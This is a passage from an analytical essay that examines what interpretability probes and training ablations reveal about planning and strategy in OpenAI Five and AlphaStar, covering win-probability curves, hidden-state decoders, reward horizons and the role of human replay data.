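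The researchers also fed the recorded game to successive versions of Rerun, the retrained agent. Without playing, each version received the observations from the match, updated its hidden state and estimated the chance of winning at every step. Version 5,000, from early in training, was still a poor player, but its estimates already roughly reflected which positions were good. Raiman and colleagues add that early versions gave lower estimates of the chance of winning. As training went on, the curves of these estimates moved closer to the one from the match, and by version 56,000 they had nearly the same shape.

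The two separately trained networks agreed so closely that the estimates in this game are unlikely to be an accident of the first training run. But the networks could still share a mistake, because Rerun had the same network design, rewards and inputs as OpenAI Five and also learned only from games against itself. If something in the inputs made Fissure hard to handle, for example, both networks would learn to underrate Earthshaker. The comparison also covers only one game, so it can't show whether the curves would match in a game that OpenAI Five was losing.

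The two networks' estimates agreed even though the finished Rerun nearly always beat OpenAI Five. Each network had learned what happens when both sides play at about its own level, so Rerun's greater strength did not necessarily raise its estimate for the same position. Two players of different strength can agree that one side has an 80% chance of winning between equals, just as a chess master and a grandmaster can agree that White is ahead.

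### AlphaStar's predicted outcome

DeepMind showed a similar number for AlphaStar in its visualisation of the second game against MaNa. It called the number "the predicted outcome" in the caption but didn't explain there how the program calculated it.

The obvious candidate is the value estimate. In the October version, which Vinyals and colleagues describe in detail, the main value estimate predicts the result itself, on the reward's scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If draws are rare enough to ignore and $p$ is the chance of winning, a perfect value estimate is

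$$v = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1,$$

so $p = (v+1)/2$, and a value of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance. The conversion may not work for every agent in the January league, because some of them had extra rewards. The agent with the Disruptor bonus could expect more reward simply because it was about to build a Disruptor, with no change in its chance of winning.

It is less clear what information the displayed prediction used. Yekun (2019) points out in notes on the design that the October version's value estimate had access to the opponent's observations, which the policy lacked. In a comparison by Vinyals and colleagues using a simplified training setup, agents won 82% of their games on average when the value estimate could use those observations and 22% when it couldn't.

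The evidence is mixed on whether the January version's value estimate used the opponent's view of the game. DeepMind wrote that the network had a "centralised value baseline". "Centralised" usually means that a value estimate combines information from several players, and Irpan connected the phrase to a method of this kind. But in his summary of the design, based on the few details available at the time, the reward predictor received the same observations as the parts that chose the actions. DeepMind wrote in the caption that the agent had no access to MaNa's view, which the visualisation also showed. The policy therefore did not use that view, but DeepMind could have fed it to the value estimate afterwards to make the visualisation.

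The difference affects what a viewer can learn from the display. If MaNa built Dark Templar in a part of the map that AlphaStar hadn't scouted, a prediction that used both players' observations would fall as soon as he started. AlphaStar would carry on as before because its policy had received no sign of the threat, but a viewer might conclude that it had detected the threat and failed to respond. A prediction that used only AlphaStar's observations would stay high until the Dark Templar appeared, and the viewer would correctly see that AlphaStar had not anticipated the attack. Without knowing which kind of prediction DeepMind displayed, a viewer can't treat it as a record of what AlphaStar had inferred.

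A viewer asked DeepMind to show the same win-probability curve for the live game that MaNa won, in which AlphaStar kept marching its army back and forth. Vinyals replied that the team hadn't looked at it yet. The curve might have shown whether AlphaStar's estimate fell while MaNa's raids were succeeding or only when his final attack arrived.

### Surprises, alternatives and plans

A win-probability estimate can show how good a position is for a particular agent, sometimes before human observers can tell. The biggest jumps in the curve are not necessarily the most important moments of the game, because a good estimate already takes into account what will probably happen next.

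Suppose OpenAI Five has an 80% chance of winning and is about to attack a tower. The attack succeeds nine times out of ten, which brings the estimate to 85%. If it fails, the estimate drops to 35%. The average of the two outcomes is

$$0.9 \times 85\% + 0.1 \times 35\% = 80\%,$$

exactly where the estimate started. The successful attack, which may have been the centre of the agent's strategy, moves the curve by only 5 points, while a failure would move it by 45. OpenAI's training rule pushes the estimates toward this kind of consistency, because the label for each segment is the estimate at its end. Large jumps therefore mark surprises. A plan that works as expected can leave almost no trace, just as OpenAI Five's own picks left none during the draft.

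The curve also doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If OpenAI Five retreats from a fight and the estimate stays at 60%, attacking might have led to 40%, 59% or even 65%. During play, the policy chose actions directly, without calculating the positions they might lead to. During the draft, however, the program had an estimate for every line-up that could follow each pick. Those estimates would show how choosing a different hero would have changed the estimated chance of winning, but not why the network rated one line-up above another. To measure an alternative action during play, OpenAI could have restarted the game from the same position many times, forced that action and counted the wins.

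Finding the reason for an estimate would require a different experiment. A researcher could change one input at a time, such as an enemy hero's position, and measure how much the estimate changed. At the 18-minute mark against OG, this might have shown whether the 95% estimate depended mainly on the three dead heroes or on the five gathered in the middle lane. The result would explain the estimate but not necessarily the attack that followed, because the policy had its own connections to the hidden state and could have used different information.

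Inferring a plan from the win probability is even harder. OpenAI Five could be 95% likely to win whether it was about to attack in the middle lane, go for another tower or retreat to buy items. To find out which it planned, OpenAI needed predictions about specific buildings and map locations.

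## Predicting OpenAI Five's plans from its internal memory

OpenAI trained predictors of that kind to investigate whether OpenAI Five planned ahead. After the public Arena games of April 2019, GamesBeat reported that OpenAI would investigate how far OpenAI Five made "macro-level decisions" and how far it relied on snap judgement and opportunistic plays. Berner and colleagues ask a similar question about a single tower, which is whether the agent plans to attack it or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

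The design and training of OpenAI Five gave some reason to doubt that it planned. The agent chose one small action at a time, 7.5 times a second. For tasks this long, researchers had developed hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent can choose a whole routine, such as going to a tower and attacking it. OpenAI had expected to need something like this, and wrote after the win over OG that it was surprised more training had been enough. Training also traced the effect of the LSTM's contents on later choices back through at most 16 decisions, or 2.1 seconds of play. Rewards much further ahead could influence the network only through its value estimate.

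Raiman and colleagues expected any longer-term plans to be in the LSTM's memory, because it was one of the only mechanisms that could keep the heroes following them. Their attempt to read those plans, along with an appendix by Berner and colleagues, is the main published effort to examine the internals of either OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. Both applied the method to self-play games and the match against OG but not to the Arena games, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what the agent's memory contained during its 42 losses there.

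### Early looks inside the network

OpenAI had shown a first version of the idea in a video posted the day after its match of 5 August 2018. Highlighted boxes marked where an extra output of the network predicted Sven, one of the heroes, would be six seconds later. The company said this gave some insight into "the model's planning" and that it could train outputs to predict other quantities, such as last hits and the number of towers.

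OpenAI Five made 45 decisions in six seconds, so the forecast covered much more than the next action. But a hero walking along a lane will usually be further along it six seconds later. The network received every visible hero's position, direction and speed, and a program that extended the hero's current path might have done nearly as well. OpenAI published neither this comparison nor an accuracy figure.

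Raiman and colleagues also studied something simpler than plans, namely whether the network had learned which things in the game are alike. It represents each item, ability and hero with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers listed pairs that do similar jobs in Dota 2. Magic stick and magic wand both store charges for healing, for example, and Gyrocopter's Call Down and Sniper's Shrapnel both damage an area from a distance.

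With random parameters, these pairs were as dissimilar as any others. By about version 5,000, they had begun to become more similar than the rest, and their similarity rose until around version 30,000. (A version is a copy of the parameters that the training program published after every 32 updates.) The average similarity over all pairs stayed near 0.03, so the network was not simply making all its embeddings more alike.

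OpenAI Five learned similar embeddings for the wand and the stick, although its training didn't specify that a wand is a better stick. Both are useful in the same situations, so training probably pushed their embeddings in similar directions. This is decent evidence that OpenAI Five learned what its tools do instead of memorising each one separately. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also published the pairs with the most similar embeddings, since some of those might make no sense to a player. However, similar embeddings don't show what the agent intends to do with a wand. To predict that, the researchers turned to the hidden state.

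### How a decoder reads the memory

Their hidden-state decoders are small networks that take the LSTM's hidden state as input and output a forecast. Earlier researchers had used simpler methods to find out what information a game agent held about the present. These decoders forecast a hero's future gold, kills, deaths and wealth rank within the team, the part of the map it would reach, and the buildings either team would destroy. The forecasts for enemy buildings were specific to each hero, such as whether Sniper would soon help destroy the outer tower in the middle lane.

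To train a decoder, the program needs a correct answer, or label, for every moment of play. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 if it doesn't. The label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma \cdot y_{t+1},\; x_t),$$

and the program works it out backwards from the event. The label is 1 just before a tower falls, $\gamma$ one step earlier, $\gamma^2$ two steps earlier, and so on. Raiman and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $1 - 1/900$. An attack 60 seconds away is 450 steps away, so its label is

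$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{900}\right)^{450} \approx 0.61.$$

| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 75 | 0.92 |
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 2 minutes | 900 | 0.37 |
| 10 minutes | 4,500 | 0.01 |

A decoder can't predict events with certainty, so training pushes its output toward the average label across situations it can't distinguish. The output therefore mixes how likely an event is with how soon it will come. An output of 0.61 could mean a certain attack in 60 seconds or a 78% chance of one in 30 seconds, because the label for an attack 30 seconds away is about 0.78, and 0.78 × 0.78 is about 0.61. Berner and colleagues warn against treating these outputs as calibrated probabilities.

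For rewards such as kills, the program adds events up instead of taking the larger value, using $y_t = \gamma \cdot y_{t+1} + x_t$, so three kills in the near future produce a higher label than one.

The training data arrived in segments of 34 seconds, so an attack 60 seconds away always fell in a later segment. As with the win-probability estimate, the program filled the gap with the decoder's own forecast at the end of the segment. Suppose the segment ends in 20 seconds and the attack comes 40 seconds after that. A good decoder will output about 0.72 at the end of the segment. Discounting over the 150 steps in the first 20 seconds multiplies this by 0.85, which again gives a label of 0.61. If the decoder fails to predict the attack and outputs only 0.2, the label will be 0.17, and the decoder will train on labels that are too low until its later forecasts improve. The researchers could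 have avoided this by saving complete games and training the decoders afterwards, but they feared that such decoders would generalise poorly or fail to capture how the agent reconsidered a plan.

The learning signal from a decoder's errors stopped at the hidden state, so the decoders could not shape the memory they were reading.

### What the decoders could forecast

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They used 4,000 other games to choose a threshold, and counted any output above it as a forecast that the event would happen. Recall is the share of actual events that the decoder forecast, and precision is the share of its forecasts that came true. A decoder can get perfect recall by forecasting an attack all the time, so the researchers also reported the F1 score, which is high only if both are:

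$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers compared versions 0 to 56,000 of the network, so their statistics probably describe Rerun, the agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch. Rerun's version numbers match that range, whereas the original agent had passed version 220,000 by the time it beat OG.

Forecasts of the agent's own objectives were at their best by about version 10,000. Forecasts of the enemy's objectives, meaning the agent's buildings that the other team would destroy, kept improving until version 56,000. The F1 scores ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.85.

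A score of 0.85 is more impressive if the events are rare. A decoder that always predicts an attack has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, the share of cases in which an attack follows. Its F1 score is then $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.57 if $p$ is 40% but only 0.10 if $p$ is 5%. Neither pair of scores comes with a value for $p$.

The early peak is curious because the agent was still far from its full strength. On OpenAI's skill scale, where a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games, Rerun reached about 210 points by version 15,000 and 258 by version 54,000. Its play improved greatly after version 10,000, but its attacks became no easier to forecast. The network may have chosen its targets in much the same way throughout and improved mainly at carrying out the attacks. Or its opponents, which were copies of itself, may have got better at stopping attacks, which would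 make any forecast less certain.

Raiman and colleagues also measured how long before each event the first correct forecast came. It came earlier with version 56,000 than with version 0, and they describe the overall result as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, or 225 to 675 decisions. In the abstract they write that the agent planned "minutes" before acting, but their chart of these lead times covers only the last 100 seconds before an event, so the shorter figure is better supported.

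Even 90 seconds isn't a measurement of how far ahead the agent looked. Labels shrink with distance, so the threshold limits how early a decoder can forecast anything. If the threshold is $\theta$, a perfect decoder that is certain of an attack can first report it

$$\frac{\ln\theta}{7.5\,\ln\gamma}$$

seconds in advance. That comes to 83 seconds for a threshold of 0.5 and 110 seconds for 0.4. The researchers didn't publish the threshold they chose, and a different one would have moved the limit. The measure is also generous in another way. It records the first time the output rises above the threshold before an event, even if the output then falls again and the decoder seems to change its mind several times.

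### Towers in the match against OG

The scores come from games between copies of the agent. The researchers also drew the forecasts on a map of the match against OG to show what they looked like against human players. Red lines ran from each hero to the enemy buildings it was predicted to attack within about 60 seconds, and green lines ran to the places it was predicted to reach.

At 18:12 on the first game's clock, around the time the win-probability estimate reached 95%, the red lines pointed to OG's towers in the middle of the map. Some 55 seconds later, the team was about to destroy them, and new lines pointed to towers inside OG's base. The heroes were attacking those towers 29 seconds after that.

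The decoders correctly predicted two attacks in a row, but these were not hard to foresee, because OpenAI Five had just killed three of OG's heroes and gathered its own in the middle lane. A commentator might well have named the same towers. The decoders would have been more impressive if they had predicted a target while the heroes were still scattered, or when two targets looked equally good.

Berner and colleagues plotted the forecasts for every hero and many of OG's buildings over the whole first game, rather than for a few selected scenes. In several cases the decoders correctly forecast that all five heroes would join an attack. In a few others, the forecast left out one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere on the map in the replay. The decoders therefore detected each hero's role and not just danger to a tower.

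The failed and interrupted attacks are more informative:

- Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower in the bottom lane, and the forecasts that they would help to destroy it rose. OG's heroes then arrived and chased them away, and the forecasts fell to zero. OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. A decoder that had only learned to recognise a doomed tower would have kept its forecast high.
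- All five heroes attacked the second tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few defenders turned up, and most of OpenAI Five's heroes ended up chasing them a fair distance from the building. The forecasts for those heroes dropped.
- In another scene the decoders forecast an attack on a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds the team had reached it, and the forecast now included a tower on the left side of the enemy base. Another 36 seconds later an enemy hero came to defend, and the forecast of a continued attack disappeared.

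The last scene probably comes from the first game, although Raiman and colleagues label it as part of the second. The game clock in the scene runs from 24:11 to 25:14, but the second game lasted only 20 minutes and 51 seconds.

Berner and colleagues cautiously describe the first of these episodes as a change of plan, writing that the two heroes "plan perhaps to kill" the tower. The second looks rather like the opportunism that OpenAI had wondered about. Heroes that had almost destroyed a tower left it to chase enemies. That may have been a good decision, since the tower fell anyway, but it is hard to call the attack a firm commitment.

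These scenes can't show how accurate the decoders were against people in general. Raiman and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts were sometimes wrong because the agent saw only part of the map and its enemies were unpredictable. They give no separate scores for the OG games. The decoders were also trained only on self-play, so their forecasts may have been wrong more often against human defenders.

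### Fight or flight

Another set of decoders forecast the rewards from killing enemies and the penalties for dying. Raiman and colleagues displayed these forecasts as bars next to each hero. In one series of screenshots, the bar for death rises sharply as enemies chase a hero, then falls as the hero runs toward its own base and narrowly escapes. In another, the bar for a kill grows as two heroes close in on an enemy, then trap and kill it.

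The researchers suggest combining these bars with the forecast of where a hero is going to tell whether it is using an action to attack, to defend or for neither purpose. This could help a spectator when a hero casts a spell that slows an enemy, since the replay alone may not show whether the hero is chasing that enemy or fleeing. A high forecast of a kill suggests that it is chasing, while a high forecast of its own death suggests that it is fleeing.

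Such a reading is plausible, but the researchers did not test how often it was right. It also assumes that the decoder's forecasts are close to what the hero is trying to bring about. The escape shows that the two can differ, because the decoder used signs of danger in the hidden state to forecast a death that the hero had not planned. The hero ran and survived.

### Whether a forecast is evidence of a plan

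Raiman and colleagues nevertheless treat the forecasts of attacks as evidence of plans. They conclude that OpenAI Five had developed "macro-action representations and goals" without anyone building a hierarchy into it. Some of the evidence supports this conclusion. The forecasts reached hundreds of decisions ahead, and they came earlier from the trained network than from the untrained one, as expected if the network had gradually learned to plan. They differed from hero to hero in ways that matched what the heroes went on to do. When defenders arrived, the forecasts changed much as a plan would.

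But all of this could also come from an agent that never plans. Imagine a hero that follows a fixed rule with no memory: if its teammates are nearby and it sees few enemies, it walks toward the nearest enemy tower and attacks; if it sees many enemies, it retreats. It applies the rule afresh at every step. A decoder that has watched enough games will learn where such heroes end up. Suppose they reach the tower 80% of the time from 60 seconds away and 90% of the time from 30 seconds away. The decoder's output will then be about

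$$0.8 \times 0.61 \approx 0.49 \quad\text{and later}\quad 0.9 \times 0.78 \approx 0.70.$$

If several defenders appear when the hero is ten seconds from the tower, and heroes carry on in only 10% of such cases, the decoder's output will drop to 0.1 × 0.92, or about 0.09. On a chart, this would look like the agent formed a plan, pursued it and gave it up, even though the hero in this example only responds to its current situation and only the decoder predicts what happens later.

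OpenAI Five could also act consistently over time without storing a plan in its LSTM. Berner and colleagues list the hero's previous action, including its target, among the inputs for the next step. A hero's position halfway to a tower also gives some indication of where it has been going. Both kinds of information make it easy for a network to continue what it was doing.

Success in predicting OpenAI Five's own attacks from its memory can't show that the memory contains plans, because the same method also predicts enemy attacks. When a decoder predicts that the other team is about to destroy a building, it is reading an expectation rather than a plan, since OpenAI Five isn't trying to lose the building. These forecasts of enemy attacks improved for longer than those of the agent's own attacks. The method evidently picks up what the network expects, whether or not the network intends it.

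The network also needs such predictions to estimate value, which it computes as a weighted sum of the LSTM's output. Towers, kills and deaths all affect the reward, so the output must contain information about which towers will fall soon and who is likely to die for the estimate to be accurate. The developers prevented the decoders' training from adding this information to the memory, but training the value estimate could still add it. A decoder might therefore read information learned for predicting reward, and the policy might make little use of that information when choosing where to go.

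For a similar reason, the improvement with training is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Raiman and colleagues don't say whether they tested every version on the same games. If each version played its own games, later versions may have been easier to predict because they attacked towers in a regular way, while heroes controlled by untrained versions wandered about. If all versions processed recordings of the same games, the early versions weren't playing those games and had no plans for them, so the improvement may show that later versions better understood what they were observing. Planning could also have contributed in either case.

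An experiment with simpler agents gives the objection empirical support. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained agents to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They then trained models to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For an agent that used an explicit planning program, predictions were correct about 40% of the time when the model had only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when it also had access to the agent's plan.

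Chung and colleagues also tested a plain network that they classed as non-planning. They had removed its LSTM, so it had no memory in which to keep a plan from one step to the next. Access to one of its inner layers still improved the predictions moderately. They suggest that the layer might have contained something like a plan, or that the network might have rearranged the raw data into a form that was easier for a predictor to learn from, but they did not determine which. The inner layer didn't help predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen square that had no effect on reward. This fits the idea that a network's internal state holds a lot of information about whatever affects reward, as towers do for OpenAI Five.

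### Two missing tests

It is unclear how much the forecasts depend on the LSTM's memory, because its hidden state also takes in the current observation. To find out, a researcher could train an identical decoder on the roughly 16,000 values that OpenAI Five received at that moment and compare the two decoders' predictions. Neither Raiman and colleagues nor Berner and colleagues report such a baseline. The closest they come is version 0, whose random parameters scramble the observation without adding any knowledge of the game. It shows roughly how well a decoder can do with a poor representation of the observation, but a decoder that received the observation directly might do much better.

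If the decoder using raw observations predicted attacks as early and as accurately as the one using the hidden state, there would be no reason to think that the memory contained a plan, because the heroes' positions would already show where they were going. If it did clearly worse, a plan would be more likely, though the second explanation from the Sokoban experiment would remain possible. The hidden state also preserves information from earlier in the game, so a fairer comparison would include a recurrent decoder trained on the whole history of observations. The hidden state would have to yield better predictions than that decoder to suggest that it contained something about the agent's choices beyond what the agent had seen.

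A decoder's size also affects what its success shows about the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in another Sokoban agent using decoders that could only add up weighted values. The smallest had 160 parameters. A decoder this simple can hardly compute a forecast by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably computed the forecast already. OpenAI's decoders had several layers and could combine facts in more complicated ways, so one of them might have learned by itself that five healthy heroes near an undefended tower usually attack it. Bush and colleagues also found that decoders given the network's internal state did far better than ones given the raw observation.

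Bush and colleagues also set a stricter standard for planning, under which an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. OpenAI's evidence bears mainly on the first condition. The abandoned attacks may hint at the second, but a forecast that changes when defenders arrive doesn't show that the agent compared carrying on with retreating. Neither OpenAI text offers evidence from inside the network for the third. Bush and colleagues called their own result the first non-behavioural evidence of planning in an agent without a built-in model of its environment. OpenAI Five was also such an agent, so their claim implies that the 2019 result did not count as evidence of this kind.

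Testing the third condition would require an intervention, which OpenAI's researchers also don't report. Suppose the heroes are walking toward a tower in the top lane. A researcher could change the hidden state just enough for the decoders to predict an attack in the middle lane instead, leave the observations unchanged, and let the game continue. If the heroes turned around and attacked in the middle lane, the information that the decoders read would help direct them. If they kept walking toward the top tower, that information would correlate with the agent's choices but not guide them.

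The duration of the effect would matter as much as its direction. If the heroes turned for a second and then went back to the top lane, the agent would be constantly choosing its target anew, based mostly on the situation on the map. If they stuck to the new target for a minute, the memory would be storing a commitment, which is much closer to the "macro-level decisions" that OpenAI was looking for. The researcher would also need to test random changes of the same size to the memory, because any large disturbance might make the heroes turn around.

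Even if a decoder is accurate, using it to alter an agent's hidden state may not change the agent's actions as intended. In the Sokoban experiments described in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), most of the decoders that predicted well had little effect on the agent's actions when used this way.

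## What changes to training and parameters showed

OpenAI and DeepMind both changed how their agents trained and measured how well the agents then played. This was easier than overwriting an agent's memory in the middle of a game, an experiment neither company published. If two training runs differ in one setting and one produces a much stronger agent, the setting probably made the difference. Such comparisons can show that a strength or habit depends on a certain reward or kind of opponent, but not how the finished network chooses an action, because very different computations can produce the same play.

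Most of OpenAI's experiments were also small. Berner and colleagues usually ran them for about a week at an eighth of Rerun's scale, and could rarely repeat one. Four identical runs differed by about 2 points on OpenAI's skill scale, where a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. Nearly all the published results are skill ratings or win rates, which seldom show whether an agent's style changed.

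### Rewards and horizons

OpenAI Five was rewarded for destroying towers, collecting gold and much else, so it might have attacked towers for the rewards rather than to win. To see what an agent would learn without them, OpenAI trained one that was rewarded only for winning. It learned far more slowly but reached a skill score of 155, compared with about 100 for a program OpenAI had written by hand. A team has to destroy towers to reach the enemy ancient, so an agent can learn to attack them without a separate reward.

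The people who watched this agent thought it played the opening poorly but coordinated fights well later. This fits the idea that the extra rewards mattered most early in the game, when the result is still far off. But the win-only agent also trained with a one-hour horizon, compared with three minutes for the ordinary agent, so the rewards were not the only difference between the agents.

Rewarding a behaviour doesn't prove that the reward caused it either. OpenAI had rewarded its one-on-one bot for creep blocking, which means walking in front of friendly creeps to slow them down. Then, according to OpenAI, a developer left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned creep blocking without any such reward. The agents could also play well despite a badly wrong reward. The first version to beat amateur teams was trained with a bug that heavily penalised heroes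 for reaching level 25.

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training it with different horizons. They kept one run at 180 seconds to separate the effect of the horizon from that of extra training. Longer horizons raised the agent's win rate against the starting agent, up to the longest ones they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank toward the end. They concluded that their method could learn actions whose benefits come 6 to 12 minutes later.

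This doesn't mean that the stronger agents looked 12 minutes ahead. With horizon $H$, a reward $t$ seconds away counts for about $e^{-t/H}$ of its full value. For a win ten minutes away, that is

$$e^{-600/180} \approx 0.04 \quad\text{or}\quad e^{-600/720} \approx 0.43,$$

depending on whether the horizon is 3 or 12 minutes. A longer horizon therefore makes winning count for much more compared with the next bit of gold. An agent might improve because training now favours better habits, such as grouping up in certain situations, without predicting anything far ahead when it plays.

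The longest horizon also proved unnecessary. Rerun trained with horizons of at most 360 seconds and still surpassed the original agent, whose horizon had reached 840 seconds.

### Sharing rewards and dividing the map

Team spirit, the setting that mixes a hero's own reward with the team average, helped or hurt depending on how skilled the agent already was. At the start, agents learned fastest with a team spirit of 0, which meant each hero kept its own reward. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon did better, and by 150 points on the skill scale, 0.5 worked best.

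OpenAI's explanation is that sharing rewards makes it harder for a beginner to tell which actions were good. If a hero earns 1 point, it receives the whole point when team spirit is 0, but when team spirit is 1, each of the five heroes receives 0.2, whatever the other four were doing. But a skilled team should sometimes give up one hero's gain for a larger gain elsewhere, which only a shared reward encourages. Berner and colleagues expected a team spirit of 1 to work best late in training, but their experiment stopped well before that stage.

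The experiment also measured only skill. Counting how often heroes died to save a teammate at each setting could have helped settle whether the shared reward caused the apparent self-sacrifice of Sheever's computer-controlled teammate.

The developers also changed training after noticing that all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane, a pattern known as the "deathball". This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. They began assigning each hero to randomly chosen lanes at the start of a training game and deducted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere, until a randomly chosen time. They later trained agents with and without this rule and found little difference in skill. The skill ratings don't show whether the agents without it learned to spread out by themselves or stayed together and did just as well.

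### When the history of training mattered

Changing one small part of the agent's play could upset the rest. Scripts originally decided when OpenAI Five bought back dead heroes. When OpenAI first gave this decision to the network, the network chose worse than the scripts had. Both teams in the training games now misused buybacks, so the agent began adapting its whole strategy to such games, and its skill fell. OpenAI then gradually raised the share of training games in which the network controlled buybacks, starting from zero. The network controlled them by the match against OG, so the early buybacks that spectators noticed were its own decisions.

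The order in which changes were introduced could also matter. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. OpenAI added it to the original agent's training in November 2018 without trouble. In the retraining, the item was available from the start, and as the agents began to use it, their rewards and skill declined. When OpenAI banned the item and repeated the run, skill kept rising.

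Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit explains the difference. The original agent's team spirit was already 1 when the item was introduced, while the retrained agents started at 0.3. At 1, rewards are fully shared, so a hero's reward doesn't depend on which teammate carries the Rapier. At lower settings, one hero's loss can be another's gain, which might make rewards too erratic for the network to learn a reliable value estimate. This is plausible, but an enemy who picks up the Rapier hurts the whole team at any setting. The original agent had also trained for five months by then, so its greater skill might explain the difference instead. OpenAI could have separated the two explanations by giving the item to a skilled agent with low team spirit.

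Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original after training with about a fifth of the computation. OpenAI wanted only to check that its final code and settings could reproduce the earlier result, so it stopped training while Rerun was still improving. The original had levelled off at a lower skill. Neither the final network design nor the difficulty of the game caused that plateau, since Rerun surpassed it with the same design in the same game.

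Rerun avoided the original's changing rules, repeated surgery, experiments with settings, and start with a much smaller LSTM, so the comparison can't show which of these held the original back. Later research suggests one possible cause is plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning from new data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) froze the last layers of an agent's network partway through training and added new ones, arranged so that the network's outputs didn't change at first. This doubled the agent's final score in the Atari game Phoenix, where it had stopped improving. It made no difference in Assault, apparently because the agent had failed to discover a necessary action.

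Those agents used a different learning algorithm from OpenAI Five's. But *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that plasticity loss is widespread in the family of methods that includes OpenAI Five's when the task changes during training, as Dota 2 did. Neither paper tested OpenAI Five itself. Adding fresh layers to its final network would have been a direct test for plasticity loss.

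Some of OpenAI Five's habits, such as its constant pressure on opponents, may also be accidents of its training history. OpenAI compared Five's strength and win-probability estimates with Rerun's, but published no comparison of their playing styles.

### How much AlphaStar owed to people

DeepMind tested AlphaStar's uses of human replays by adding them one at a time. Vinyals and colleagues used a simplified setup with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and 10 billion steps of training. At the speed they report, an agent in the full 44-day league would have processed about 190 billion steps. They rated each agent by playing it against a fixed set of test agents.

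| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Game's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Game's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from imitation | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy summaries from replays | 1,540 |

The scale starts at 0 for a program that never acts. By the paper's formula, a 400-point lead means winning about 73% of games. In chess ratings, the same lead means winning about 91%, so these gaps represent smaller differences in strength than they would in chess.

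Without human data, the agent ended up weaker than the game's easiest opponent in the test. Human play was useful during reinforcement learning as well as for the initial imitation. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation at first, but the agent gained another 380 when DeepMind also penalised it for moving away from the play it had imitated.

Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of aircraft. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops will do worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. It would have to stumble on a long sequence of correct actions to discover that aircraft can be good, and ordinary training will discourage it from building them long before that. An agent that keeps some of the human tendency to build aircraft continues to practise with them.

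The strategy summaries added the last 140 points. The extra reward for following a summary's build order depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's sequence into the human one. The agent therefore kept practising openings it might otherwise have dropped.

These results suggest that many of AlphaStar's strategies came from people, while reinforcement learning made it far better at choosing among those strategies and executing them. On Battle.net, the agents trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, better than 84% of players. The final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275. They improved by playing against other agents, while the penalty kept pulling them back toward human play.

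The ratings measure strength, however, not where a strategy came from. The agent without human data might have found strategies of its own with more training or with intermediate rewards like those in Dota 2. OpenAI Five started from random parameters and imitated no one, yet it repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's, a tactic professionals had adopted only in the previous few years. An agent can evidently arrive at a human strategy without copying it, so AlphaStar may not have learned even its familiar openings from human games.

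The edit distance could also help check Kelazhur's opposite view, that AlphaStar's strategies were entirely its own. Large distances between its openings and even the closest human ones in the training data would support that view. DeepMind reported no such comparison.

### Opponents, speed and hidden information

The league's exploiters made AlphaStar's main agents stronger. In the simplified setup, main agents that trained only with one another reached a rating of 1,540. Adding exploiters that targeted the main agents raised this to 1,693, and adding those that looked for weaknesses in the whole league raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues, using the least exploitable mixture of agents from each. On this measure, the same two additions raised the score from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

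The exploiters' strategies were often narrow. Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles in which agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. Across the league, they found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents seem to have learned to handle many specialised strategies instead of adopting one themselves. The exploiters' strategies also drew partly on human play, because the training program regularly reset exploiters to the network trained to imitate human players.

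An agent could have a high rating and still have a serious weakness. One trained by plain self-play was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of an agent that also played against past versions. But it had forgotten how to beat some of its old strategies, and its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

DeepMind also ran a version of the test that Irpan had wanted after the January match, training agents with different speed limits. Halving the October limit of 22 actions in five seconds barely changed the agent's rating, from 1,540 to 1,536. Cutting the limit to a tenth reduced the rating to 1,145. More surprisingly, doubling the limit also lowered the rating, to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have focused on controlling units more precisely during training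 and learned fewer strategies.

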